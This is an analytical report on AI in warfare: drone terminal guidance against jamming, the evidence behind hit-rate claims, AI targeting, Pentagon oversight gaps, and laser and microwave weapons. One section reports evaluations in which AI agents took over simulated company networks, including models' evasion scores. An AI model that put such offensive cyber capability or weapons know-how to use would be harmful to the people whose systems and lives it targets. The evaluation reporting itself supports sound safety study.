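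Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, made a similar claim. He told the news site Ynet that an AI system produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where analysts had previously found about 50 a year. Like the American official, he gave the number of targets, which is easier to measure than how many were correct or important.

### Guiding a drone through jamming

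Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by radio. A jammer disrupts the radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Russian units often place small jammers beside valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control in the last few seconds. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Even a good link may have a delay of two or three seconds, which makes it hard to hit a moving truck.

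Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without its link to the pilot. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. In a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame in the camera's picture while another steers the drone. A neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves. If the pilot locks on before the drone comes within the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the link that the jammer would cut. The drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions because a person selected the target.

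Another widely used system, the VGI-9, gives a drone something like cruise control. A pilot who sees the signal fading can lock the drone's height, speed and direction, let it cross the jammed area, and look for a target on the far side.

Longer flights need a substitute for satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam. An onboard computer compares camera images with stored satellite images and maps of the terrain. Some long-range Ukrainian drones use this method to follow routes of more than 1,000 points that avoid Russian air defences. But Bondar found that operators of the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, mostly steer the last stretch themselves.

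Little of this requires a powerful AI model. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, distinguishes full AI from machine learning trained for a predictable job, such as homing in on a target. It describes Russian and Ukrainian drones as using mostly this kind of machine learning, with limited AI added. A narrow model needs less memory and processing power, which matters on a drone the size of a dinner tray, but it is less accurate. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

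Fibre-optic cable also protects drones from jamming, without any AI. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a cable back to the pilot. The enemy can't jam it, and the pilot keeps a clear picture all the way to the target. But the drone has to carry the spool and can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Terminal guidance should therefore add most on long flights and for units that have no fibre. Comparing it only with radio-controlled drones overstates its benefit where fibre is an option.

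### Where the 70 to 80% figure comes from

Journalists and analysts often repeat that terminal guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figure comes from a study by Bondar, who writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed it was correct. It is an estimate shared by people with experience of the front, not the result of a trial in which guided and unguided drones flew against the same targets under the same jamming.

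Breaking Defense (2025), an American trade publication, soon repeated the hit-rate claim. It combined the claim with Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, and predicted a twelvefold increase in killing power. The gain would be much smaller for a fixed number of drones. If half of them became four times as likely to hit, there would be two and a half times as many hits. In August 2026 Steckler cited the hit rates as a finding of the study, though he added that the strikes remained imprecise.

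The study itself gives reasons for caution. It says guidance makes success three to four times more likely, which fits a rise from 20% but not from 10%, which would be at least sevenfold. Front-line operators told Bondar that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%, so the module might only double an expert's hit rate. Ukraine also began buying just 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. Such a small batch could easily have gone to better units or easier targets.

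A hit does not always destroy the target. Current systems land within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so a drone may strike a tank on its thickest armour. The hit rate would also be much lower if it counted drones that crashed or ran out of battery before locking on. For example, if 60 of every 100 drones got close enough to lock on and 75% of those hit, the hit rate per launch would be 45%.

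The economic case holds despite most of these doubts. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. At illustrative prices, a $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs $3,333 a hit. Adding a $100 guidance module that raises the rate to 75% cuts this to $800.

| | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
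| $100 module, rate as claimed | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| $300 module, rate as claimed | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |
| $100 module, half the claimed gain | $600 | 45% | $1,333 |

Bondar puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Steckler puts it at $300. For an ordinary pilot, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15% to 18%, and a $300 module does so if it raises the rate to 24%. A skilled pilot's hit rate must rise more, from 40% to 48% for the $100 module or to 64% for the $300 module.

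Terminal guidance also reduces crews' exposure to enemy fire and the time needed to train them. To get 100 hits, a unit must fly about 667 drones at a 15% hit rate but only 133 at 75%, and each flight exposes a crew to fire. Soldiers can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes extensive practice. These reductions matter to a country short of recruits, although every drone still needs a pilot to launch it and find the target.

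### When numbers beat quality

Whether an army should buy better drones or more of them depends on how quality and numbers combine. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a famous answer during the First World War. Suppose that army A has *A* units, each destroying enemies at a rate *a*, and army B has *B* units, each destroying enemies at a rate *b*. If every unit aims at a particular enemy, each army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

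- A loses units at the rate *bB*.
- B loses units at the rate *aA*.

The quantity *aA*² − *bB*² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so the two sides are evenly matched when *aA*² equals *bB*². This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's fighting strength equals the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number.

An army of 200 units of quality 1 has a strength of 1 × 200², or 40,000. An army of 100 units needs a quality of 4 to equal it, because 4 × 100² is also 40,000. Numbers count for more than quality because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more units. If 200 units fight 100 of the same quality to the end, the larger side wins with about 173 left.

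The law assumes that every unit can see and reach every enemy, that fire shifts at once from destroyed targets to surviving ones, and that nobody retreats, hides or receives reinforcements. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, a larger force also offers more targets. Strength is then quality multiplied by the number of units, and 100 units need only twice the quality to match 200.

Attack drones fit the square law poorly. An FPV drone destroys itself when it hits, so it resembles a shell more than a soldier. Two hundred drones with a 15% hit rate average 30 hits, as do 50 drones with a 60% hit rate, so a fourfold gain in quality makes up for a fourfold shortage in numbers. The square law may fit drone crews better, since they survive to launch again and opposing crews hunt one another. Even then, one jammer can stop every drone on its frequency, however many the enemy sends.

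Evidence for Lanchester's square law from past battles is mixed. In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), J. H. Engel found that the law closely matched American troop numbers on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily count of Japanese troops. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes had daily figures for both sides and found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted the data well. The square law explains why a general might prefer many cheap drones to a few excellent ones, but it isn't reliable enough to predict who would win.

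### How many drones, and how many use AI

Counts of drones often mix machines that work in quite different ways, and only some of them use AI.

| Kind of drone | What steers the final approach | AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV | The pilot | No |
| Fibre-optic FPV | The pilot, through a cable | No |
| FPV with terminal guidance | Software, after the pilot picks a target | Yes |
| Basic Iranian Shahed | An autopilot flying to preset coordinates | No |
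| Russian V2U | Software that reportedly picks its own target | Yes |

A drone can fly without a pilot on board and still contain no AI. An attack with no soldiers on the ground can also depend on human control throughout. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people steered them remotely.

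Ukraine publishes the most about its drone output. It built about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs, and expects to build 8 to 10 million in 2026. AI-enhanced models made up about 0.5% of the 2024 total, although Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. Steckler writes that many FPVs now include some AI, but most are still only as effective as their pilots. The AI-enhanced share has clearly grown since 2024, but it could be far short of the half Ukraine hoped for.

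Ukraine's newer medium-range drones rely more heavily on AI. Since late 2025, Ukraine has used large numbers of them, including the American-designed Hornet, against Russian supply convoys 30 to 200 km away. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the drones as semi-autonomous and says the campaign has begun to shift the initiative towards Ukraine. If that is right, the shift is stronger evidence of military value than any hit rate, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed compared with the drones' range and numbers.

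Russia also makes millions of drones a year, according to Steckler, and most of them are FPVs. It builds its own version of the Shahed too. Iran's output is harder to establish, but its drones show that large numbers can burden a defender even without AI. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 at Israel along with missiles. Israel and its allies shot down nearly all the drones, but they had to use costly aircraft and interceptors to do it. Israel has long built loitering munitions. Its Harpy, which dates from the last century, searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source. It can choose a target without a person or modern machine learning.

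Michael said the United States had made only about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now had a stockpile of about 500,000. The first number must refer to a narrow category, since an American general said in 2016 that the Army alone already had thousands of drones. Michael also had a political reason to make the contrast look large. The stockpile equals only about three weeks of Ukraine's expected output for 2026. However, Michael was comparing a stock with a yearly rate of production, and Ukraine uses up drones in combat almost as fast as it makes them. Neither figure includes a count of drones that contain AI.

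### Cyber operations

Someone attacking a computer network studies it, finds a flaw in one machine, steals passwords, uses them to reach the next machine, and repeats this until they control their target. A language model can do this as an agent, meaning a program that acts in a loop. Given an instruction, some tools and access to a machine, it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. For an armed force, this could replace hours of work by people who are scarce and take years to train.

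Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most informative tests. It built a cyber range, or simulated company network, called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

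A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But luck is unlikely to explain the change from no successes to several. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, got through nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

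Testers can use a simulated network to see whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help. They know every flaw they put in, so they can measure exactly how far it gets. But in AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders watch for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore evidence about small, poorly defended networks, and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. The tests also don't measure whether a model could hide in an enemy's network for months and strike on a chosen day, which armed forces may want.

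*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports a similar limit in OpenAI's newest model. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but failed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A military attacker needs to both break in and stay hidden, and the models seem to have improved faster at breaking in.

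Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own code. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how British officials tried this on government software. They got the best results by giving models small, tightly defined tasks and keeping a human expert involved in anything important. When the work was organised this way, many models scanned code about equally well. An organised defender might therefore not need the best model, though it would still have to install the fixes before an attacker exploited the flaws.

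An attacker's lead may not last long either. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The strongest open model, China's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. AISI warns that open models may not match the sudden jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. If they do catch up at the same pace, a state that gains an advantage from a new model would have months to use it before much poorer states could run something similar.

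## Why armies gain less than the technology promises

American forces in Iran could process far more targets than before, but Steckler found no strategic success as a result. One explanation for this kind of gap is that war lacks the conditions that make AI work well in business. Another is that armed forces are slow to buy, test and learn to use anything new. A government deciding how much to spend needs to know which matters more, because reform can help an army adopt technology faster but can't create those conditions in war.

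### Why software that works in business may fail in war

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the fullest case that war itself limits what armies gain from AI. Lindsay, a political scientist, breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes labelling a photograph or translating a sentence as well as forecasting rain. Judgment means deciding which outcomes one prefers, and by how much. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

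Lindsay argues that the AI available when he wrote, including ChatGPT, automated only prediction. It worked in business because companies could supply the data and the agreement on goals that it also needed. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of earlier trips, and because passenger, driver and company broadly agree on what a good trip is. Institutions such as technical standards, contracts and courts support that agreement by keeping data consistent and discouraging cheating.

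AI tends to perform worst in the conditions that produce wars. Wars break out where institutions are too weak to make enemies keep their agreements, and each side gains by deceiving the other. Wars are also rare, so there are few examples to train software on, and an enemy who works out what the software predicts will do something else. Even on one side, generals, ministers and allies may disagree about which targets are legitimate and what would count as winning.

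To make this more precise, Lindsay uses eight conditions for automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A task suits machine learning if it has:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- plenty of recorded examples
- clear goals and feedback
- no need for long reasoning or common sense
- no need to explain the decision
- some tolerance for error
- a pattern that changes slowly
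- no need for physical dexterity

He thinks only tolerance for error is easier to find in war, and a hostage rescue has none. If AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, the pattern will also change faster and so be harder to learn.

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable by being repaired in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. He was writing about hand-written rules, not machine learning, but his objection applies to any weapon that is first tested under real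 conditions in the war it was built for.

Lindsay still expects AI to be useful in supply, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, which resemble civilian office work. He also expects it to suit censorship and surveillance, because an authoritarian government can control the data and its officials agree on what threatens them. If so, some rulers will gain more from using AI against their own citizens than against a foreign army.

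### Cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb had worked out the distinction between prediction and judgment in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Similarly, when machines make prediction easier, good data and people who can decide what to do with the results become more valuable.

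Suppose a vehicle is either a missile launcher or a bus, and software reports a probability, *p*, that it is a launcher. Let *V* be the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of hitting a bus. Firing does more good than harm on average when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *V*). An officer who gives *C* and *V* equal weight should fire above 50%. If hitting a bus is nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the threshold is 90%. Better software can move *p* closer to 0 or 1, but it can't determine what *C* and *V* should be. Those depend on law, politics and the aims of the war, and may change from week to week.

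A commander can sometimes settle them in advance and leave the rest to a machine. Whether that is wise depends on both the data and the judgment, as these illustrative cases show:

| | The right response is agreed | The right response is disputed or varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Shooting down a missile that is heading for a ship | Choosing targets in a well-mapped city |
| **Poor data** | Attacking tanks under camouflage the software has never seen | Deciding whether to widen a war |

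Software can act alone against the missile, but people must do nearly all the work of deciding whether to widen a war. In the city, software can predict while people decide. The camouflaged tanks are the riskiest case, because everyone agrees that enemy tanks are targets and may not notice that the software's identifications are guesses. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this case premature automation.

Armies that adopt AI will need more skilled people to prepare data, repair systems and interpret results, which is a problem for a country that hoped to need fewer recruits. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, Steckler reports, although autonomous features were becoming more common.

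Enemies will also attack the data and judgment that military AI depends on. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and China reportedly trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data. Lindsay adds that an enemy may attack civilians or prolong the war to learn how much suffering a country will bear, because an army that fights with machines reveals little about this.

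### What Ukraine and general models change

Ukraine is the strongest counterexample. Years of fighting have given its programmers a steady supply of data and quick feedback on what works. Steckler found that Ukraine had cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Unlike the missile shield Parnas wrote about, a cheap drone doesn't have to work the first time. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, his side stops using it.

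The Avengers team's experience supports both sides of the argument, since the Russian withdrawal undermined its first models but the team rebuilt them. Lindsay could fairly reply that such a team is exactly the kind of institution AI needs, but if every success counts as proof of a good institution, his theory can't be wrong. The theory is more useful as a guide to which tasks AI will succeed at. Steering a drone into a target that a pilot has already picked is a narrow task with a clear goal, and AI that does this has spread quickly, while AI that chooses the target without a pilot has spread much less.

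General models are a newer challenge to Lindsay's argument. An ordinary image recogniser needs thousands of labelled examples of what it has to find, but a general model, trained on a vast range of text and images, can often take on a new task from written instructions. Lindsay wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, and parts of his list of obstacles are now out of date. He included long chains of reasoning, but Claude Mythos Preview had to complete one to take over AISI's simulated network. If the intelligence official's figures for Iran are right, adding a general model to Maven raised the number of targets fivefold.

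But a general model still needs current facts, such as which building the enemy left last month, and an enemy will try to hide them. The newest models are also hard to fit on a small drone. Steckler writes that systems combining images with language-based reasoning are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations, and that drones running reasoning models take too long to decide. General models have therefore weakened Lindsay's argument about data more than his argument about judgment.

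### Eight bottlenecks in the American armed forces

Steckler puts more of the blame on the armed forces and the government around them. In a case study of autonomous drones, he identifies eight bottlenecks, only one of which is purely technical.

| Bottleneck | What slows autonomous drones | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Bad weather, decoys, scarce data, small onboard computers | Technical |
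| Culture | Attachment to familiar aircraft, reluctance to report failure | Organisational |
| Bureaucracy | Slow purchasing rules, divided responsibility | Organisational |
| Politics | Unstable budgets, lawmakers who protect old programmes | Organisational |
| Industry | Expensive labour, dependence on Chinese parts | Economic |
| Testing | Long trials, too few testers | Both technical and organisational |
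| Integration | Missing training, doctrine and supplies | Mostly organisational |
| Oversight | Human approval of missions and attacks | Organisational, partly by design |

The technical problems are serious. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but it still relies on remote staff for difficult situations. No army has comparable data from its next battlefield. The data problem is also partly organisational. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was scattered and unlabelled.

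The cultural problem is clearest in the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The commander of an earlier experiment in Iraq said that pairing helicopters with drones raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. But the ageing Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and some units stopped taking it to war. The Army continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler saw the failure at first hand, in a squadron that the Army honoured in 2021 partly for its commitment to the idea, though his examples lean towards the part of the Army he knew.

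Bureaucracy hurt the Replicator Initiative, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the deadline. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming. Two officials involved told Steckler that a committee of the armed services had chosen the aircraft, and that separate offices then managed the drone and its munition.

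In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74% to try to save time on testing. That may cause delays later if troops receive weapons that don't work. A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests the Pentagon could also go faster by using methods that quick companies use, such as involving testers early. The review found that policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out these methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

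Military units may not adopt software even when it is ready to install. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off an AI-based update, unsure about using it in combat. Human approval also limits how much speed an army can gain, because a program that finds a target in seconds saves little time if approval takes an hour. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

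Steckler expects a major war with a country such as China to remove most of these obstacles, but not quickly enough, because factories and training take time even in an emergency. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. He would keep some obstacles, because testing and human approval protect soldiers and civilians.

One of his own cases suggests that the system can move faster than the list implies. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. It is a simple weapon based on a proven design, so it avoided many of the problems that slow an autonomous one. Software such as Maven needs no factory, so the eight bottlenecks probably slow it less.

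### What the GAO's survey of ten projects can show

The Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy is supposed to settle doubts like the warship captain's. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which call for oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. The theory is that troops will adopt software sooner if they have good reason to trust it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, examines how well the department has carried out the policy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and GAO surveyed officials about ten of them.

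KJZZ reports their answers:

- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Ten answers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. GAO did not draw the ten at random, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as selected cases. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Most of the officials also reported at least first steps towards following the tenets.

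A team that reported no risks may not have looked for them, so identifying risks may be a sign that a team is doing its job. Some projects were at an early stage, so an official might reasonably not know about monitoring yet. The four projects with unaligned requirements are more worrying, because contractors build what the requirements specify. But the tenets are guidance in a memo, so those four teams had not necessarily broken a rule.

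GAO's findings about the oversight staff are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the services with these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ found that it had done neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

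### The strike on a school in Iran

In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Hindustan Times reports that the United States had mistaken the school for a military target and that the strike killed more than 100 people, including dozens of children. Steckler puts the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. The military opened a formal investigation, and an American admiral said in May that it was nearly finished, but the government had not released the findings by November.

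An AI targeting system was involved in planning the strike, but its role is not publicly known. It may have used old data about the building or misread a recent image. People may have chosen the target themselves and used the software only to pass it on or match it to a weapon. An officer may also have accepted a bad recommendation too readily, an example of automation bias. These possibilities call for different remedies, since fresher data would not stop an officer from approving whatever appears on the screen, and even a careful officer might miss an error in a database that everyone trusts.

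Armies made such mistakes before they had modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the American account, planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. The Minab strike therefore does not yet show whether AI makes these errors more or less common. To judge the software's part, investigators would need a record of what it recommended, what data it used and who checked the result.

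## AI compared with laser, microwave and acoustic weapons

Governments that want more fighting power for less money can also buy laser, microwave and acoustic weapons. Laser and microwave weapons, known as directed-energy weapons, damage or disrupt a target with a beam instead of a projectile. Acoustic weapons use intense sound to warn, repel or injure people.

Cheap drones have strengthened the case for lasers and microwaves, because missiles are an expensive way to shoot them down. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) cites a press report that American warships fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in about 15 months of fighting the Houthis. The Navy pays from several hundred thousand dollars to several million for each air-defence missile. A ship that runs out of missiles may have to sail hundreds of miles to reload, while a laser can keep firing as long as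 it works and the ship has fuel.

### How beams spread

All of these weapons lose strength with distance, partly because every beam spreads. Even a perfect beam has a minimum width, which physicists call the diffraction limit:

spot width ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × range ÷ aperture

The aperture is the width of the mirror, antenna or loudspeaker that sends out the beam. These illustrative cases show how much the wavelength matters:

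| | Wavelength | Aperture | Spot width at 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 1.06 micrometres | 0.3 m | 0.9 cm |
| Microwaves | 3 cm | 3 m | 24 m |
| Sound | 14 cm | 1 m | 340 m |

A laser can burn one part of one drone. A microwave beam can reach several drones at once, but each drone receives only a small share of the power. Sound spreads so widely that it can't be aimed at just one person in a distant crowd.

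### How a laser destroys a drone

A laser weapon heats one spot on its target until the skin melts, a wing fails or the electronics burn. At 2 km, the laser in the table has a diffraction limit of 1.7 cm:

2.44 × 0.00000106 m × 2,000 m ÷ 0.3 m = 0.017 m

Real beams are wider because the mount shakes (jitter) and turbulent air bends the light. If these effects widen the spot to 5 cm, it covers about 20 square centimetres, and a 50 kW beam delivers about 2.5 kW per square centimetre. That width is realistic for a good modern system. The UK Government's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones* claims that DragonFire, Britain's naval laser, can hit a £1 coin from a kilometre away. The coin is 2.3 cm wide, so the same aiming error would be just under 5 cm at 2 km.

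The beam must then stay on the same spot for a period called the dwell time. Melting through a millimetre of aluminium takes roughly 260 joules per square centimetre. Bare aluminium reflects most of the light, so if the metal absorbs a tenth of it, the laser needs about one second. At 10 km, the spot would be 25 cm wide if it grew in proportion to the range, and melting through would take 25 times as long. Heat would also escape into the surrounding metal and the passing air, so the beam might never burn through.

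Bad weather can stop a laser. By a common definition, visibility is the distance over which about 2% of the light gets through without scattering. If the visibility in fog is 1 km, a beam that travels 2 km arrives with about 2% of 2% of its power, or 0.04%. A laser also needs a clear line of sight, so it can't hit a drone behind a hill or a boat below the horizon.

Even in clear weather, a laser beam heats the air in its path, and the warm air spreads the light. This effect, called thermal blooming, is worst when a target flies straight at the laser, because the beam keeps passing through the same air. The Congressional Research Service notes that most tests have used targets that cross in front of the laser instead. Those tests probably overstate how well a laser could protect its own ship from a missile aimed at it.

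Experts disagree on how much laser power each kind of target requires. Some analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimate that about 100 kW is enough for drones, small boats and artillery shells, 300 kW for cruise missiles that fly across the beam, and 1,000 kW for ballistic missiles. In 2024 the Pentagon considered about 150 kW feasible, so lasers in the next few years will mostly be weapons against drones and other small targets.

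### DragonFire, Iron Beam and HELIOS

The UK Government announced in November 2025 that the DragonFire laser had shot down drones capable of 650 km/h at a test range in the Hebrides. The government puts the cost at £10 a shot but did not publish the number of misses or the weather on the day. The demonstrator is in the 50 kW class, and a £316 million contract covers the first two destroyers, according to JED's *UK Contracts MBDA for DragonFire MDC High Energy Laser Weapon*. That comes to £158 million a ship, though some of the money probably pays for development.

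The first Type 45 destroyer is due to get its laser by the end of 2027. An official declined to confirm that date in July, according to *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers* (Thomas, 2026). But the plan was still in place when *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026) reported that Britain was also exploring a version for use on land.

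Israel's lasers have the best combat record. They shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in the autumn of 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. A laser smaller than Iron Beam, the full-size system with a planned range of about 10 km, seems to have shot down many of them. Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of Rafael, which makes Iron Beam, said the smallest of the company's lasers had shot down dozens of drones, according to JNS's *Israel becomes first nation to deploy ‘historic’ laser defense system* (2025).

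Israel's defence ministry said in September 2025 that its Iron Beam laser had intercepted rockets, mortars, aircraft and drones in trials. The army received its first system that December, but acknowledged in March 2026 that it wasn't using Iron Beam regularly in the war with Iran. In August, a senior defence official said the army still had only one system and that it was not operational (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*).

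Rafael has claimed the opposite, saying that Iron Beam became operational after use against Iranian missiles and drones, according to FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s Iron Beam laser air defence system enters operational service in Israel*. The official's account deserves more weight, because Rafael sells the weapon and its own managers told Zomer that it needed adjustments. By November, sources were telling The Jerusalem Post that Israel would use its lasers more widely by the end of the year.

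Zomer reports that each Iron Beam interception should cost a few shekels, while an Iron Dome interceptor can cost tens of thousands. But Israel would need many lasers to save much money. The air force says it would need 14 Iron Beam batteries to have a significant effect. Even if each battery protected everything within 10 km, 14 would cover only about a fifth of the country.

HELIOS, a 60 kW laser on the American destroyer *Preble*, has the most detailed cost estimates. In 2021 the Navy estimated that a laser of this size would cost about $100 million to buy and $1.15 a shot to fire, compared with $9.20 a shot for a 480 kW laser. After tests at sea, the acting head of the Navy, Admiral James Kilby, said in April 2025 that he was not ready to "go all in" on buying lasers. The Navy's budget request for 2027 has since cut HELIOS funding to little more than upkeep, according to Laser Wars' *The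 US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years*. The Marine Corps has returned five smaller lasers to Boeing, and the Air Force has abandoned one made by Raytheon.

American laser weapons often stall between prototype and regular purchase. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023) found that the Pentagon was spending about $1 billion a year on directed energy, and traced much of the trouble to poor planning for this transition. The Navy, for example, had no written agreements on who would take over the prototypes GAO reviewed. The problem is an old one, and experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (2024) say the Pentagon has spent billions on programmes that never matured.

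Enthusiasm for directed-energy weapons has nevertheless returned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April that the military needed hundreds of them, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $201 million for one of its main laser research programmes, up from $120 million, according to Laser Wars' *The Pentagon’s FY2027 Budget Bet on Directed Energy Weapons*.

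### Microwaves against groups of drones

A microwave weapon can disable a drone without burning a hole in it. Its pulses create voltages in the drone's antennas, wires and circuit boards, which may restart the processor or destroy a component. Microwaves may therefore stop drones that jamming can't, such as those that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or use onboard software to finish an attack.

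The beam spreads as it travels, which limits its range. At twice the distance, it covers four times the area, so each drone receives a quarter of the power. Britain's defence ministry says its experimental radio-wave weapon works at up to 1 km and costs about 10p a shot. The effect also depends on the drone's wiring and the pulse's angle, so a weapon that works against one model may not work against another. Metal shielding and electrical filters offer some protection, but they add weight and cost. The defender must also keep the beam away from friendly electronics.

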